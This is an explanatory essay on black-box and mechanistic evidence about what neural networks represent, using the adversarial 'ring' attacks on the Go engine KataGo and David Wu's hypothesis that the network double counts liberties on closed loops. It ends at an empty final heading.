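# Black-box and mechanistic evidence about what neural networks represent

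## Claims about what a network represents, and the evidence for them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Engineers choose the procedure and the training data, but they don't choose how the trained network computes its outputs, and they usually don't know. People often explain a network's behaviour by saying what it represents, for example, that a language model "keeps track of who is speaking" or a chess engine "sees the threat to the king". Some of these claims rest on measurements of the network's internal state, but many rest only on observations of its behaviour. Two networks can behave identically and still compute in very different ways, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network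 internals.

The main example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) shows that an opponent can still beat it by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99%. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that versions Wu later trained on ring positions still lost to variants of the attack. One possible explanation is that the network miscounts the ring's liberties, the empty points that keep its stones on the board. This is a claim about the inside of a network, and nobody can test it until it has a definite meaning.

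### Go, and the network that plays it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group, removing it from the board, by filling the last one. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can never capture a group with two separate eyes, because a stone placed in either eye would have no liberty. In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board, reducing it to a single liberty with every move, and the outcome depends on what is at the far end. A cyclic group is one that forms a large ring.

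A person counts a ring's liberties by following the stones around, adding up the empty points beside them, and stopping at the starting place. A network can't mark a starting place in this way. It consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the previous layer, and the weights determine how much each earlier number contributes. A unit's activation is the number it takes while the network processes a particular board position. Activations change with the position, but the weights stay fixed after training.

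Most of KataGo's layers are convolutions. A convolution computes new numbers for each point of the board from the numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Information about a stone therefore reaches only nearby points at each layer and needs many layers to cross the board. A procedure that passed counts from stone to neighbouring stone would need even more layers, because it would have to go all the way around the ring. KataGo has one shortcut, global pooling, which feeds summaries of the whole board back to every point. Its designers also give it some precomputed facts, including a map of the stones that a ladder could capture.

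Two of the network's outputs matter for play. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates who will win. KataGo combines them in a tree search. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves that have a high policy probability, or that have done well so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the new value into the estimate for every move on the path. After hundreds or thousands of such steps, KataGo picks a move based on the accumulated results. The search corrects many of the network's errors. It is much worse at correcting an error that the value output repeats in every position along a line of play, because no evaluation contradicts the error until the search reaches the capture itself.

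Training pushes KataGo's policy output towards the results of its search and its value output towards the winners of its self-play games. If the network contains a liberty count, it is there because something like a count helped with these predictions, and it may not be the count that a Go teacher would recognise.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Let X stand for the number of liberties that a ring has. Somebody who says that the network "miscounts liberties" might mean, or have evidence for, any of four things:

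1. **Dependence:** the network's output varies with X.
2. **Decodability:** a separately trained predictor can recover X from the activations.
3. **Use:** the network uses a representation of X.
4. **Algorithm:** the network computes X by a particular algorithm A.

An experimenter can test dependence with an input edit, a controlled change to the position. She fills the ring's liberties with enemy stones one at a time and reads the value output after each. If the value falls, the output depends on X in those positions, or on something that changed along with X. An added stone can also destroy an eye or join two enemy groups, so she needs edits that change the liberties in several different ways, and others that change the eyes and connections but not the liberties. The claim is refuted if the value output stays flat across well-chosen edits, but a fall only establishes a cause at the input,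 not what happens between the input and the output.

Decodability brings in the activations. The predictor is called a probe, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, shows how its success measures information. Write H(X) for the uncertainty about X before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(X | h) for what remains afterwards. The information that the activations carry about X is the difference:

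I(X; h) = H(X) − H(X | h)

A probe's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) can never be smaller than H(X | h), so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry information about X. Suppose half of the rings in a test set have more than six liberties and half have fewer, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which kind a ring is. If a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the answer. A high loss is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a better probe might have found it.

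Successful decoding can be misleading evidence, especially in Go. The board position determines the number of liberties, so a powerful enough probe could count them itself from any activations that preserve the stones. Decodability is therefore interesting only when the probe is simple and does clearly better on the activations than on the raw board. For instance, decoding ladder captures from KataGo's early layers would show almost nothing, because the network receives them as input.

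Even a good, simple probe can't rule out that the network computes a liberty count and then ignores it, so the claim that the network uses the count needs further evidence. A used representation is an internal state that carries information about X and affects the output because of that information. To test for one, the experimenter changes the activations, for example by activation patching, which copies in activations from a different board position. If she changes the supposed count from nine to three and leaves the board alone, the value output should fall about as far as it does for real rings with three liberties. The direction and size of the change matter because damaging activations at random usually changes the output too, whether or not the damaged units count liberties. The claim fails if the output doesn't change, or if it changes in a way that a change in liberties would not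 explain.

The algorithm claim concerns how the network computes the count. For example, each stone might start with the number of empty points beside it, and successive layers might add in the totals of neighbouring stones. If so, partial totals should appear at particular layers, and the network should have trouble with a ring of stones, where totals could travel all the way round and be counted twice. If the partial totals are missing, or if changing them does not change later totals, then this algorithm is wrong, although the network may still use a liberty count that it computes another way. Barez and colleagues stress that an intervention that changes a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than a precise account of the mechanism behind it.

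The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme, dividing evidence into behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels. Its mechanistic level covers both use and algorithm. These are worth separating because a researcher can show that a network relies on some state without knowing how the network computes it. Taken literally, "miscounts liberties" means at least that the network uses an internal count of liberties and that this count is wrong. It becomes a claim about the algorithm if someone adds that the ring shape causes the error by sending the count round in a circle.

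*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows what it takes to support all four in a simpler game. It examines a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on an 8 by 8 grid. Earlier researchers had noticed that this type of network behaves as if it plans ahead. It does well at puzzles that one careless push can make unsolvable, and better still with extra computing time. But a network that had learned many rules of thumb might behave the same way. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used the activations for a single square, yet the probes far outperformed the same kind of probe on the raw board. The researchers then changed those activations and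 steered the network into carrying out different plans. Finally, they described the algorithm as resembling a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. This is the paper's strongest claim and, as is common, the one with the weakest evidence, because it rests mostly on observing how the decoded plans grow rather than on interventions like the steering.

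### What makes an internal state a representation

Claims about what a network represents are informative only if "representation" has a restricted meaning. Yetman (2025) complains in *Representation in large language models* that people in machine learning apply the word to practically anything that lies causally between input and output. Under that usage, every activation in KataGo is a representation, so calling an activation one explains nothing.

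Philosophers of mind have asked for more than correlation. According to a view that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces to Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Function explains how a state can be in error. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong about the fuel only because its job is to indicate the fuel. A theory based on correlation alone would struggle to explain this error, because it could always redescribe the stuck gauge as an accurate indicator of "full tank or stuck needle". This is Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, and it applies to the ring. Suppose some state in KataGo takes high values for safe groups with many liberties and also for doomed rings. It might be a liberty count that goes wrong on rings, or a correct measure of something else that tracks liberties in ordinary games, such as how much empty space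 lies near a group's stones.

Harding turns this tradition into three conditions and proposes a test for each:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A successful probe shows this.
- **Use.** The system uses that information for its task. The test is to remove the information from the activations, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse.
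- **Misrepresentation.** The state must be able to be wrong. To show that it is wrong about a particular input, the experimenter corrects it, again leaving everything else alone, and sees whether the output improves.

The condition "leaving everything else alone" matters a great deal. Harding gives the example of a language model that fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". An experimenter erases the information about which nouns are singular, the preference disappears, and she concludes that the model was using that information. But the same activations also carried the sentence's grammatical structure, and her edit scrambled that too. Liberties and eyes could share activations in KataGo in the same way. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties give nearly the same readings before and after the edit, but concedes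 that this requirement will need relaxing in practice. Choosing the probes is also a problem, because they stand in for whatever the later layers do with the activations, and nobody has a complete account of which probes are good stand-ins.

With those cautions, the third test gives "miscounts liberties" a fairly exact meaning. Suppose the probes read nine liberties for a ring that has three, and researchers set the internal count to three. If the value output then drops from near-certain victory towards the correct value, the network was miscounting. If it stays at 99%, the wrong count did not cause the error. If the probes read three from the start, the count was right, and later layers either misused it or failed to use it. The test of use should be run on ordinary positions, because erasing a wrong count could easily leave KataGo's play on a ring no worse, or even improve it. By Harding's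 definition, that would mean the network was not using the count there.

Yetman handles failure differently. He proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. He does not claim that these conditions are necessary. Robust behaviour need not be successful. Somebody who navigates Toronto with the map turned the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. This is a good reason not to infer from KataGo's defeats that it has no representation of liberties. But Yetman has no separate condition about error, and the claim about the ring is a claim about error, so this case needs Harding's third condition.

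### Access and evidence

More access to a network does not necessarily make an explanation of it better. With black-box access, researchers can supply inputs and observe only the final outputs, such as a Go program's moves. White-box access lets them also read and change the weights and activations. Wang and colleagues gave their attacking program grey-box access, which falls between the two. The program could run KataGo's network on any position and read the result, but it could not see the weights.

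Access determines which experiments are possible, not whether anyone has run them. KataGo's weights are public, so everyone who has offered a theory about the ring could have examined them. A theory formed by watching games is still a guessed interpretation, meaning a claim about internal workings that someone inferred from behaviour and nobody has checked inside the network. Looking at the weights is not enough to check it. Harding points out that researchers can already state exactly what arithmetic a network performs, but that this tells them very little about what the network does with higher-level properties. In KataGo's case, the weights are not labelled to show which multiplications, if any, represent liberties.

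Measurements of a network's activations can also fail to establish what it represents. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differ by a single stone, which closes the ring on one board and leaves it open on the other. They found a clear divergence in a few channels (sets of activations that each cover the whole board) at layer 26. This is mechanistic evidence in a broad sense, since it comes from the activations and bears on how the network computes its outputs. Barez and colleagues would call an analysis mechanistic only if it also established causes by intervening on the internals. The comparison identifies channels worth investigating, but it does not show that they hold a liberty count or that the value output depends on them.

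Someone without access to a network's internals can still run an experiment by changing one stone in a board position and measuring the effect on the output. The resulting evidence is black-box, because it comes only from inputs and outputs, but it is also causal, which makes it the right kind of evidence for a claim that the output depends on that stone. It can even refute a claim about the network's internals, if that claim implies a definite prediction about how the output will respond. The evidence is limited to the positions tested, and it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same results for the changes made.

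The value output illustrates what grey-box access can add. It is hidden from an opponent, but a researcher can read it as one of the network's outputs. Reading it reveals nothing about the layers that produced it, but it does narrow the possible explanations for KataGo's mistake. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% and often collapsed only one move before its ring was captured. Wang and colleagues could therefore exclude, for most of the game, the possibility that KataGo had registered the danger early and found no defence, which the moves alone would have left open. The evaluation itself was wrong, but the value output cannot show whether the cause was a bad count, a good count that later layers did not use, or the absence of any count.

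## The Go attack and the explanation guessed from behaviour

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. To look for weaknesses in it, Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, in nearly the same way but against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It also runs a tree search. At KataGo's turns in the search, it feeds the position to KataGo's network and draws a move from the policy output, which requires grey-box access. This method models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search and underestimates its strength otherwise.

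The adversary's network began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so its first opponent was an early version. Whenever it was winning often enough, Wang and colleagues moved it on to a stronger version, and eventually they gave the strongest version more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. (A visit is one pass of the search from the current position down to a new one.)

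The first adversary they trained won by a trick that has little to do with rings. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game at a moment when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The team patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result, and then repeated the training. The second adversary, which took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo itself, won by capturing rings. It used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

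| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. It still lost most of the games with ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search does help. With 500,000 visits instead of 1,600, KataGo found the winning move in eight of ten positions from games it had lost to an earlier adversary. But the final adversary, which had trained against more search, set traps that took longer to close. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits. Each position was its last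 chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary is otherwise a bad Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked roughly as a beginner. The game records on the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, show how much its results depend on one capture. Against KataGo with ten million visits, it typically won by around 100 points or more, but it lost one game by 282.5 points.

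### What happens in a game

One game that Wang and colleagues analyse is typical. The adversary played so poorly in the opening that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group in one corner that looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it. KataGo's surrounding stones came to form a closed ring, which the adversary slowly surrounded from move 74 onwards. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. As in most of these games, KataGo's evaluation did not reflect the coming loss until very late.

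People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 against the strongest bot available on the same server, a KataGo program that other people ran. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, an independently trained Go engine, when each had 100,000 visits per move. His wins show that the weakness is more general than a few memorised move sequences. A person can describe it in ordinary Go terms and use the description to predict what KataGo will overlook in a new game. This is good evidence for a claim about how KataGo behaves, but it does not show why KataGo behaves that way.

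The adversary did much worse against engines it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), another strong engine. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves in these games, so its predictions were often wrong. Even so, these few wins are unlikely to be luck. In the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack, one of the paper's authors pointed out that anybody who won 3.5% of their games against the world's top-ranked human would probably be among the top 250 players. The adversary loses to weak amateurs, and it won these games with rings as well.

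### Wu's explanation

David Wu set out his explanation in the same discussion. It starts from the fact that convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, one layer at a time, as in a game of telephone. Each layer has its own weights, so training has to find every step of such a relay separately. Wu thinks that training would easily arrive at a relay for liberties, in which some channels carry partial counts along the connected stones of a group. For a stone in the middle of an east–west row, it would work like this:

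1. A count of three arrives from the east, meaning that the stones on that side have three liberties between them so far.
2. The stone has one liberty of its own, to the north, so a count of four goes on to the west.
3. A count of one arrives from the west. With the stone's own liberty added, a count of two goes on to the east.
4. Nothing passes to the south, where there is an enemy stone.

The total for the whole group, as computed at any one stone, is that stone's own liberties plus the counts that have arrived from each side. Take a chain of five stones that contribute 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 liberties, with each liberty credited to a single stone. After two rounds of passing, the middle stone has its own 2, a count of 1 from the left and a count of 1 from the right:

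2 + 1 + 1 = 4

This is correct and stays correct no matter how many more rounds follow, because nothing lies beyond the ends of the chain. The same is true of any group shaped like a tree, which may branch but never loops.

On a ring the counts never reach an end. Take eight stones in a closed loop that contribute 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0 liberties, so that the true total is 3. After seven rounds the first stone has received the liberties of all seven other stones from one side, which come to 2, and the same 2 again from the other side:

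1 + 2 + 2 = 5

After fifteen rounds each count has gone past the first stone itself and then round the rest of the ring a second time, so each side delivers 2 + 1 + 2 = 5:

1 + 5 + 5 = 11

In general, in a ring of n stones with T liberties in all, a stone with ℓ liberties of its own has a count of 2kT − ℓ after kn − 1 rounds. The error begins before the first lap ends. In the example, the count is already 4 after five rounds, when the fourth stone's liberty has reached the first stone from both directions.

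This ring is small only to keep the arithmetic short. Wu's explanation concerns rings that stretch across a large part of the board. Eight stones are just enough to enclose a single point, and he expects no trouble from rings of that size, because a few layers can cover the whole shape at once, and because such rings are extremely common and the network needs to recognise them anyway to find eyes. The arithmetic also simplifies the network by repeating one rule exactly at every step. A real network has a fixed number of layers, so a count could go round a large ring only a few times at most, and the layers need not all add in the same way.

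A network could avoid double counting if each message also carried a label for where its liberties came from or which part of the ring it had already covered. Wu argues that this would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and that training offers almost no reward for it. He had described the idea more loosely in *Ars Technica article about go*, on a Go forum where he posts as lightvector. In that version, the network in effect walks along the group in every direction, counting "eyes and/or liberties" until it runs out of stones, which never happens on a large ring. He estimates that this method is right in over 99.9% of natural games. Even when it is wrong, the ring is often safe for other reasons, so the wrong count does no harm.

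Wu was over 70% confident that the account is right in outline and that, even if its details are wrong, convolutional networks plus a shortage of ring positions are the main reason for the failure. He did not claim that much confidence in the specific algorithm, the relay of partial counts. In a later comment on the kind of count the network has settled on, he wrote that he was offering a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

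### The evidence he had

Wu's best evidence comes from editing the input positions. He compared positions in which a ring of stones surrounds an enemy group with positions in which a similar group is still surrounded, but the surrounding stones do not form a connected loop. (The attacker can cut the ring where its stones meet only diagonally, without letting the inner group out.) KataGo consistently misjudged the first kind and had no trouble with the second. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. Wu posted a diagram and a summary but no figures for each position, so it is hard to say how large or uniform the effect was.

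Wang and colleagues made a more tightly controlled version of the same edit by changing a single stone. In one pair of boards, taken from a real game, opening the ring did not change any group's liberty count, any group's safety or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. Together with Wu's edits, this is strong evidence that the value output depends on whether the ring is closed. Double counting liberties would produce this result, but so would any other internal quantity that is wrong on closed loops.

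Wu also entered test positions by hand into the independently trained engines Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and reports that all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did. A video cited in the paper's discussion shows the Chinese engines Golaxy and FineArt making the same mistake. These tests help explain the adversary's low win rates against engines other than KataGo. An engine may misjudge every ring and still seldom lose to the attack, because its usual moves happen not to build rings or because nobody has optimised an attack against it.

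An error that recurs in five or six engines is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the engines all used convolutions and learned by broadly the same method of self-play, so the shared error can't show which of the two is responsible. One of the paper's authors raised this question in the discussion, noting that some researchers consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play produces exploitable players. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant points directly, would do better. His account therefore made no firm prediction about the obvious experiment of attacking a transformer engine. *Adversarial policies in Go* later reported that a transformer engine loses to ring attacks too.

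His third piece of evidence is that large rings are rare. He guesses that rings which are not safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and tends to make the Go news. In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include some self-play games that start from ring positions. Wu gives their share as a few tenths of a percent, and Wang and colleagues give it as 0.08%. He reports that within two months the network's predictions had shifted dramatically on many such positions and were still improving. He reasonably concludes that the network had seen far too few rings before. But when rings are rare, any wrong method that works on ordinary groups would go uncorrected, so the improvement supports the broad half of his explanation but is little evidence for or against the relay.

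### A doubt about interior liberties

The blogger had read a short version of Wu's theory and felt that it could not be the whole story. In the attack, some of the ring's liberties usually lie inside it, between the ring and the group it surrounds. KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with interior liberties, and the blogger wondered why, if it can count those liberties, it should fail in the attack.

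Wu replied that his theory predicts this success. KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be what matters. His edits support this and rule out interior liberties as a rival explanation, because the error did not depend on where the liberties were. A better basis for the blog author's unease is that neither the objection nor the reply gives any reason to think that the ring makes KataGo miscount liberties in particular.

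### Complications

KataGo doesn't have to count all liberties for itself, because its input marks the stones of every group that has one, two or three. In an earlier forum discussion, *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, Wu, again writing as lightvector, explained that counting the liberties of large groups is hard for these networks. Leela Zero has to learn it because its designers give it as little Go knowledge as possible. As far as he could tell, blind spots about liberty shortages disappear entirely once a network receives the counts as input, though it may still misjudge whether a group is safe. KataGo has to work out the count for a ring with ten liberties, but when only two are left, the input contains the correct number. Yet KataGo often stays confident until one move before the capture. Either something is overriding the correct count at that stage, or the fault lies in a quantity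 other than liberties.

Wu regards eyes as the better candidate. He has said that all his black-box experiments suggest the same misjudgement about eyes, and he advised researchers who wanted to look inside a Go network to start there. The relay would work the same way for eyes. If a ring has one real eye, the network would count it twice at a stone on the far side, once from the left and once from the right. In the training data, a group with two eyes is almost always alive whatever surrounds it, so the network would probably treat the ring as permanently safe. A group with many liberties but no eyes, however, will still die if it is surrounded by groups that can't be captured. A false second eye therefore explains the network's near-certainty of winning more directly than a false tenth liberty does, and it might also explain how the network could disregard a correct liberty count in its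 input.

Even where liberties matter, a strong player hardly ever needs the literal number. The useful number in a fight is what Wu calls "fighting liberties", roughly the number of moves that the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. In his example, a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye. The opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move, so the capture takes three moves and the group has three fighting liberties. A group may also have four fighting liberties against one neighbour and six against another, because some of the extra moves are needed in only one of the two fights. The number may not be whole when the outcome depends on a ko, a situation in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone.

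Wu would therefore expect a network to represent something fuzzier than a liberty count, probably a collection of rules of thumb. This makes the claim that the network miscounts liberties harder to test. A probe trained to recover literal liberties might do poorly on ordinary groups even if the network tracks fighting liberties very well. On a ring, the same probe might give a wrong reading even if the network has made no error, because literal and fighting liberties differ there.

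Wang and colleagues report two more findings that a relay along connected stones doesn't easily explain. First, about 40% of the way through its training, the adversary was using a different method to beat KataGo without search. It got KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by many stones that KataGo could capture at once, and then captured the whole group. In most cases the group was not a ring. This method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so the ring is clearly the more serious weakness, but without search KataGo's network seems to have trouble with the liberties of large groups in general. Second, KataGo also appears to misjudge some rings with one stone missing, although a strict relay would stop at the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network treats these rings as closed anyway. That may be right, since good players also treat stones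 as connected when the opponent can't separate them, but the relay would then be looser than the one in the arithmetic.

### A wrong count, or a correct measure of something else

Later in the discussion, Wu restated his idea as a choice between two "abstractions" that a network might learn. The first is the ordinary concept of counting all the empty points next to the group. The second is a recipe that starts at one stone, adds up the empty points beside it, does the same for each neighbouring stone of that colour and so on outwards without turning back, and subtracts something where the group touches the same empty point from several sides. A programmer could make the second equivalent to the first by keeping a list of the points already visited. Without the list, the recipe uses less memory and works on trees but fails on loops, a common mistake when people write such code by hand. Wu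 considers the first abstraction more elegant and the second easier to compute. The two differ in so few positions from natural games that a slight difference in ease of learning could determine which one a network learns.

If KataGo has learned the second abstraction, it isn't obvious that it miscounts anything. We could say that it represents liberties and gets them wrong on rings, or that it represents the result of the recipe and gets that right everywhere. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, with a definite formula in place of the vague "something else that tracks liberties". Appealing to function doesn't easily settle the matter, because training favours whatever helps to predict moves and winners, and the two quantities helped equally in nearly every position the network saw. Harding's test of misrepresentation doesn't settle it either. If an experimenter changes a ring's internal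 count from nine to three and the value output improves, she has corrected a liberty count on the first reading, but replaced an accurate result with an inaccurate one on the second.

The second reading has the advantage of predicting particular mistakes, whereas "a liberty count that fails on rings" is compatible with almost any wrong number. The recipe implies that the excess should grow with the number of liberties on the ring and vanish when the ring is cut. If the values read from a network's activations followed that pattern across different rings, it would be more informative to say that the network computes the recipe, whatever one calls the result.

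The choice mattered to the people in the discussion because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different learning systems, human and artificial, tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world makes those concepts the convenient ones to learn. The blog author had been certain that any strong Go program would have sound concepts of liberties and of living and dead groups, since Go is a simple game with few concepts, and took the attack as evidence against the hypothesis. The attack counts only slightly against it if KataGo almost has the human concept, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. It would count much more if every repair left room for a new exploit.

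Another participant argued that even a near miss damages the hypothesis. If every learner is drawn towards natural concepts, a network should not settle on a concept that is only slightly different from one of them. Yet KataGo seemed to have learned a concept that agrees with liberties almost always, but not always. Wu's proposal weakens this objection because it makes the neighbouring concept simple in its own right. If so, the engines that share the error might even be evidence for convergence, since several separately trained networks would have learned the same concept. But that concept would not be the one people use, and the networks might agree only because their designs are similar. A third participant doubted that the attack counted against the hypothesis at all, because the adversary had found a weakness that people could recognise and describe using their own Go concepts.

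Each of these positions assumes something about what is inside the network. The blog author wished somebody would find out which algorithm KataGo uses, but supposed the network was too large for existing methods. A researcher who had studied Leela Zero's internals replied that it was probably possible to get a rough idea of why the attack works, although one group that had looked into a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

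## Testing the Go explanation without opening the network

Wu's explanation combines four claims, and evidence against one of them need not count against the others:

1. The closed ring causes the error.
2. The network keeps a running count of liberties or eyes and passes it along connected stones.
3. On a ring, the network adds the same liberties or eyes to the count more than once.
4. Training led to this method because KataGo is a convolutional network and large rings are rare in its games.

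Wu's input edits are good evidence for the claim about the ring. The running count and the double counting would be inside the network, where experiments on inputs and outputs can't observe them directly. Most of the later experiments concern the claim about training. Researchers can test its two halves separately, by making rings common or by replacing the convolutions, and Tom Tseng and colleagues did both in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

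### Making rings common

If KataGo loses to ring attacks because its training included so few rings, training on more of them should fix the problem. Wu began using ring positions to start a small share of KataGo's self-play games, and the new networks stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained versions of that adversary further against the new networks, and one version won 65% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring, won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network.

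Wu's ring positions may have been too small a share of the training games. Tseng's team used a much larger share in nine rounds of iterated adversarial training. In each round, they trained a KataGo network to beat the current adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new network. The network played 18% of its training games against the adversary, compared with Wu's few tenths of a percent. With 256 visits per move, it soon won over 95% of its games against each adversary. Yet the final adversary still beat the final network in more than half of their games.

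The team also trained a separate adversary against the final network, starting from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before the original had begun to use rings. The new adversary still learned a ring attack.

| Network attacked | Its visits per move | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the network's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
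| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Final network of the arms race | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Final network of the arms race | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Same network, separate adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |

The defences helped. The separate adversary won only 4% of its games when the network had 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo. But the arms race also weakened the network in ordinary play, and it lost 66% of games to the KataGo network it had started from.

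Rings were not rare for this network, so a shortage of them can't fully explain the weakness, but it may have seen too little variety. All nine adversaries built rings, but the rings differed in size and position, and especially in the shape of the group inside. People find these variants about equally easy to answer, usually by capturing the inner group in time, but a network that had mastered one variant often failed on the next. Wu thinks this is because there is an enormous number of different ring fights. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none, the inner group may be alive or dead, and each group may have any number of liberties. An adversary needs only one combination that the network gets wrong. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, he says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to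 get wrong, but he still calls the problem unsolved and says that people are not entirely sure of its cause.

These results are only weak evidence about whether the network double counts. A network that had learned to keep track of which points it had already counted should handle any ring, whatever lies inside it. So training probably taught the network to treat particular kinds of ring as exceptions, rather than replacing the flawed method with a correct one. A network could learn such exceptions whether its underlying method was double counting or something else.

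### Replacing the convolutions

For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go engine around a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. They trained it from scratch by self-play, following KataGo's recipe in most other respects. In *Vision transformer*, a page on their website, they rate it level with the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits per move and report that it won two of three games against professional players.

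The transformer still lost to rings. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78%, even with the transformer at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo without computer help, also beat the transformer with a ring.

This result shows that convolutional networks aren't the only ones with the weakness. Tseng and colleagues write that it disproves the hypothesis that the built-in tendencies of convolutional networks cause the weakness, but the same weakness can have different causes in different networks, just as lung cancer in people who never smoked doesn't show that smoking is harmless. Convolutions might have led KataGo to learn a bad method that the transformer learned for another reason.

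The transformer might even have learned the same method. Its layers can connect distant points directly, but it still has to work out which distant stones belong to the same group. That requires checking that an unbroken chain of stones links them, and an obvious way to do this is to work outwards from neighbour to neighbour. The transformer could pass a liberty count along at the same time, and it would then make the same error on a ring.

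The result counts much more strongly against a different explanation than against Wu's, though the two are easily confused. *Beyond the Board*, a blog post by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the experiments, gives the reason for trying a transformer. Convolutions process nearby points together, so they may struggle with a ring larger than their field of view. If that were KataGo's problem, a transformer should do well, because its field of view covers the whole ring. This explanation was already doubtful, because the KataGo network that lost to the original adversary had 40 blocks of layers, enough for information to cross the board more than twice. Wu's explanation is that the information does travel around the ring, but the network adds it up wrongly.

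One participant in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* gave up his earlier guess that convolutions were to blame, but noted that the attack on the transformer looks different, so the original attack might still be convolutional in some sense. The new adversary does tend to produce crowded boards and small groups inside the ring. Wu replied that it is still a ring attack and that the particular variant an adversary uses means little. The original adversary won 2.5% of games without retraining, which supports Wu's view because the attack in those games was exactly the same.

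Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A network that only plays against itself may settle on a flawed way of judging groups because neither side ever exploits the flaw. In one game against professionals, the transformer lost after mishandling a complicated opening called the flying dagger, which fits this suspicion. The same opening had troubled earlier engines until KataGo's training included hand-made positions to correct the problem. The transformer's training had no such positions. One game is slight evidence, but this blind spot, too, appeared in engines with different architectures. The self-play explanation is also compatible with most of Wu's, since a double count could easily be the flawed way of judging groups that self-play settles on.

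### How much the transformer result should change

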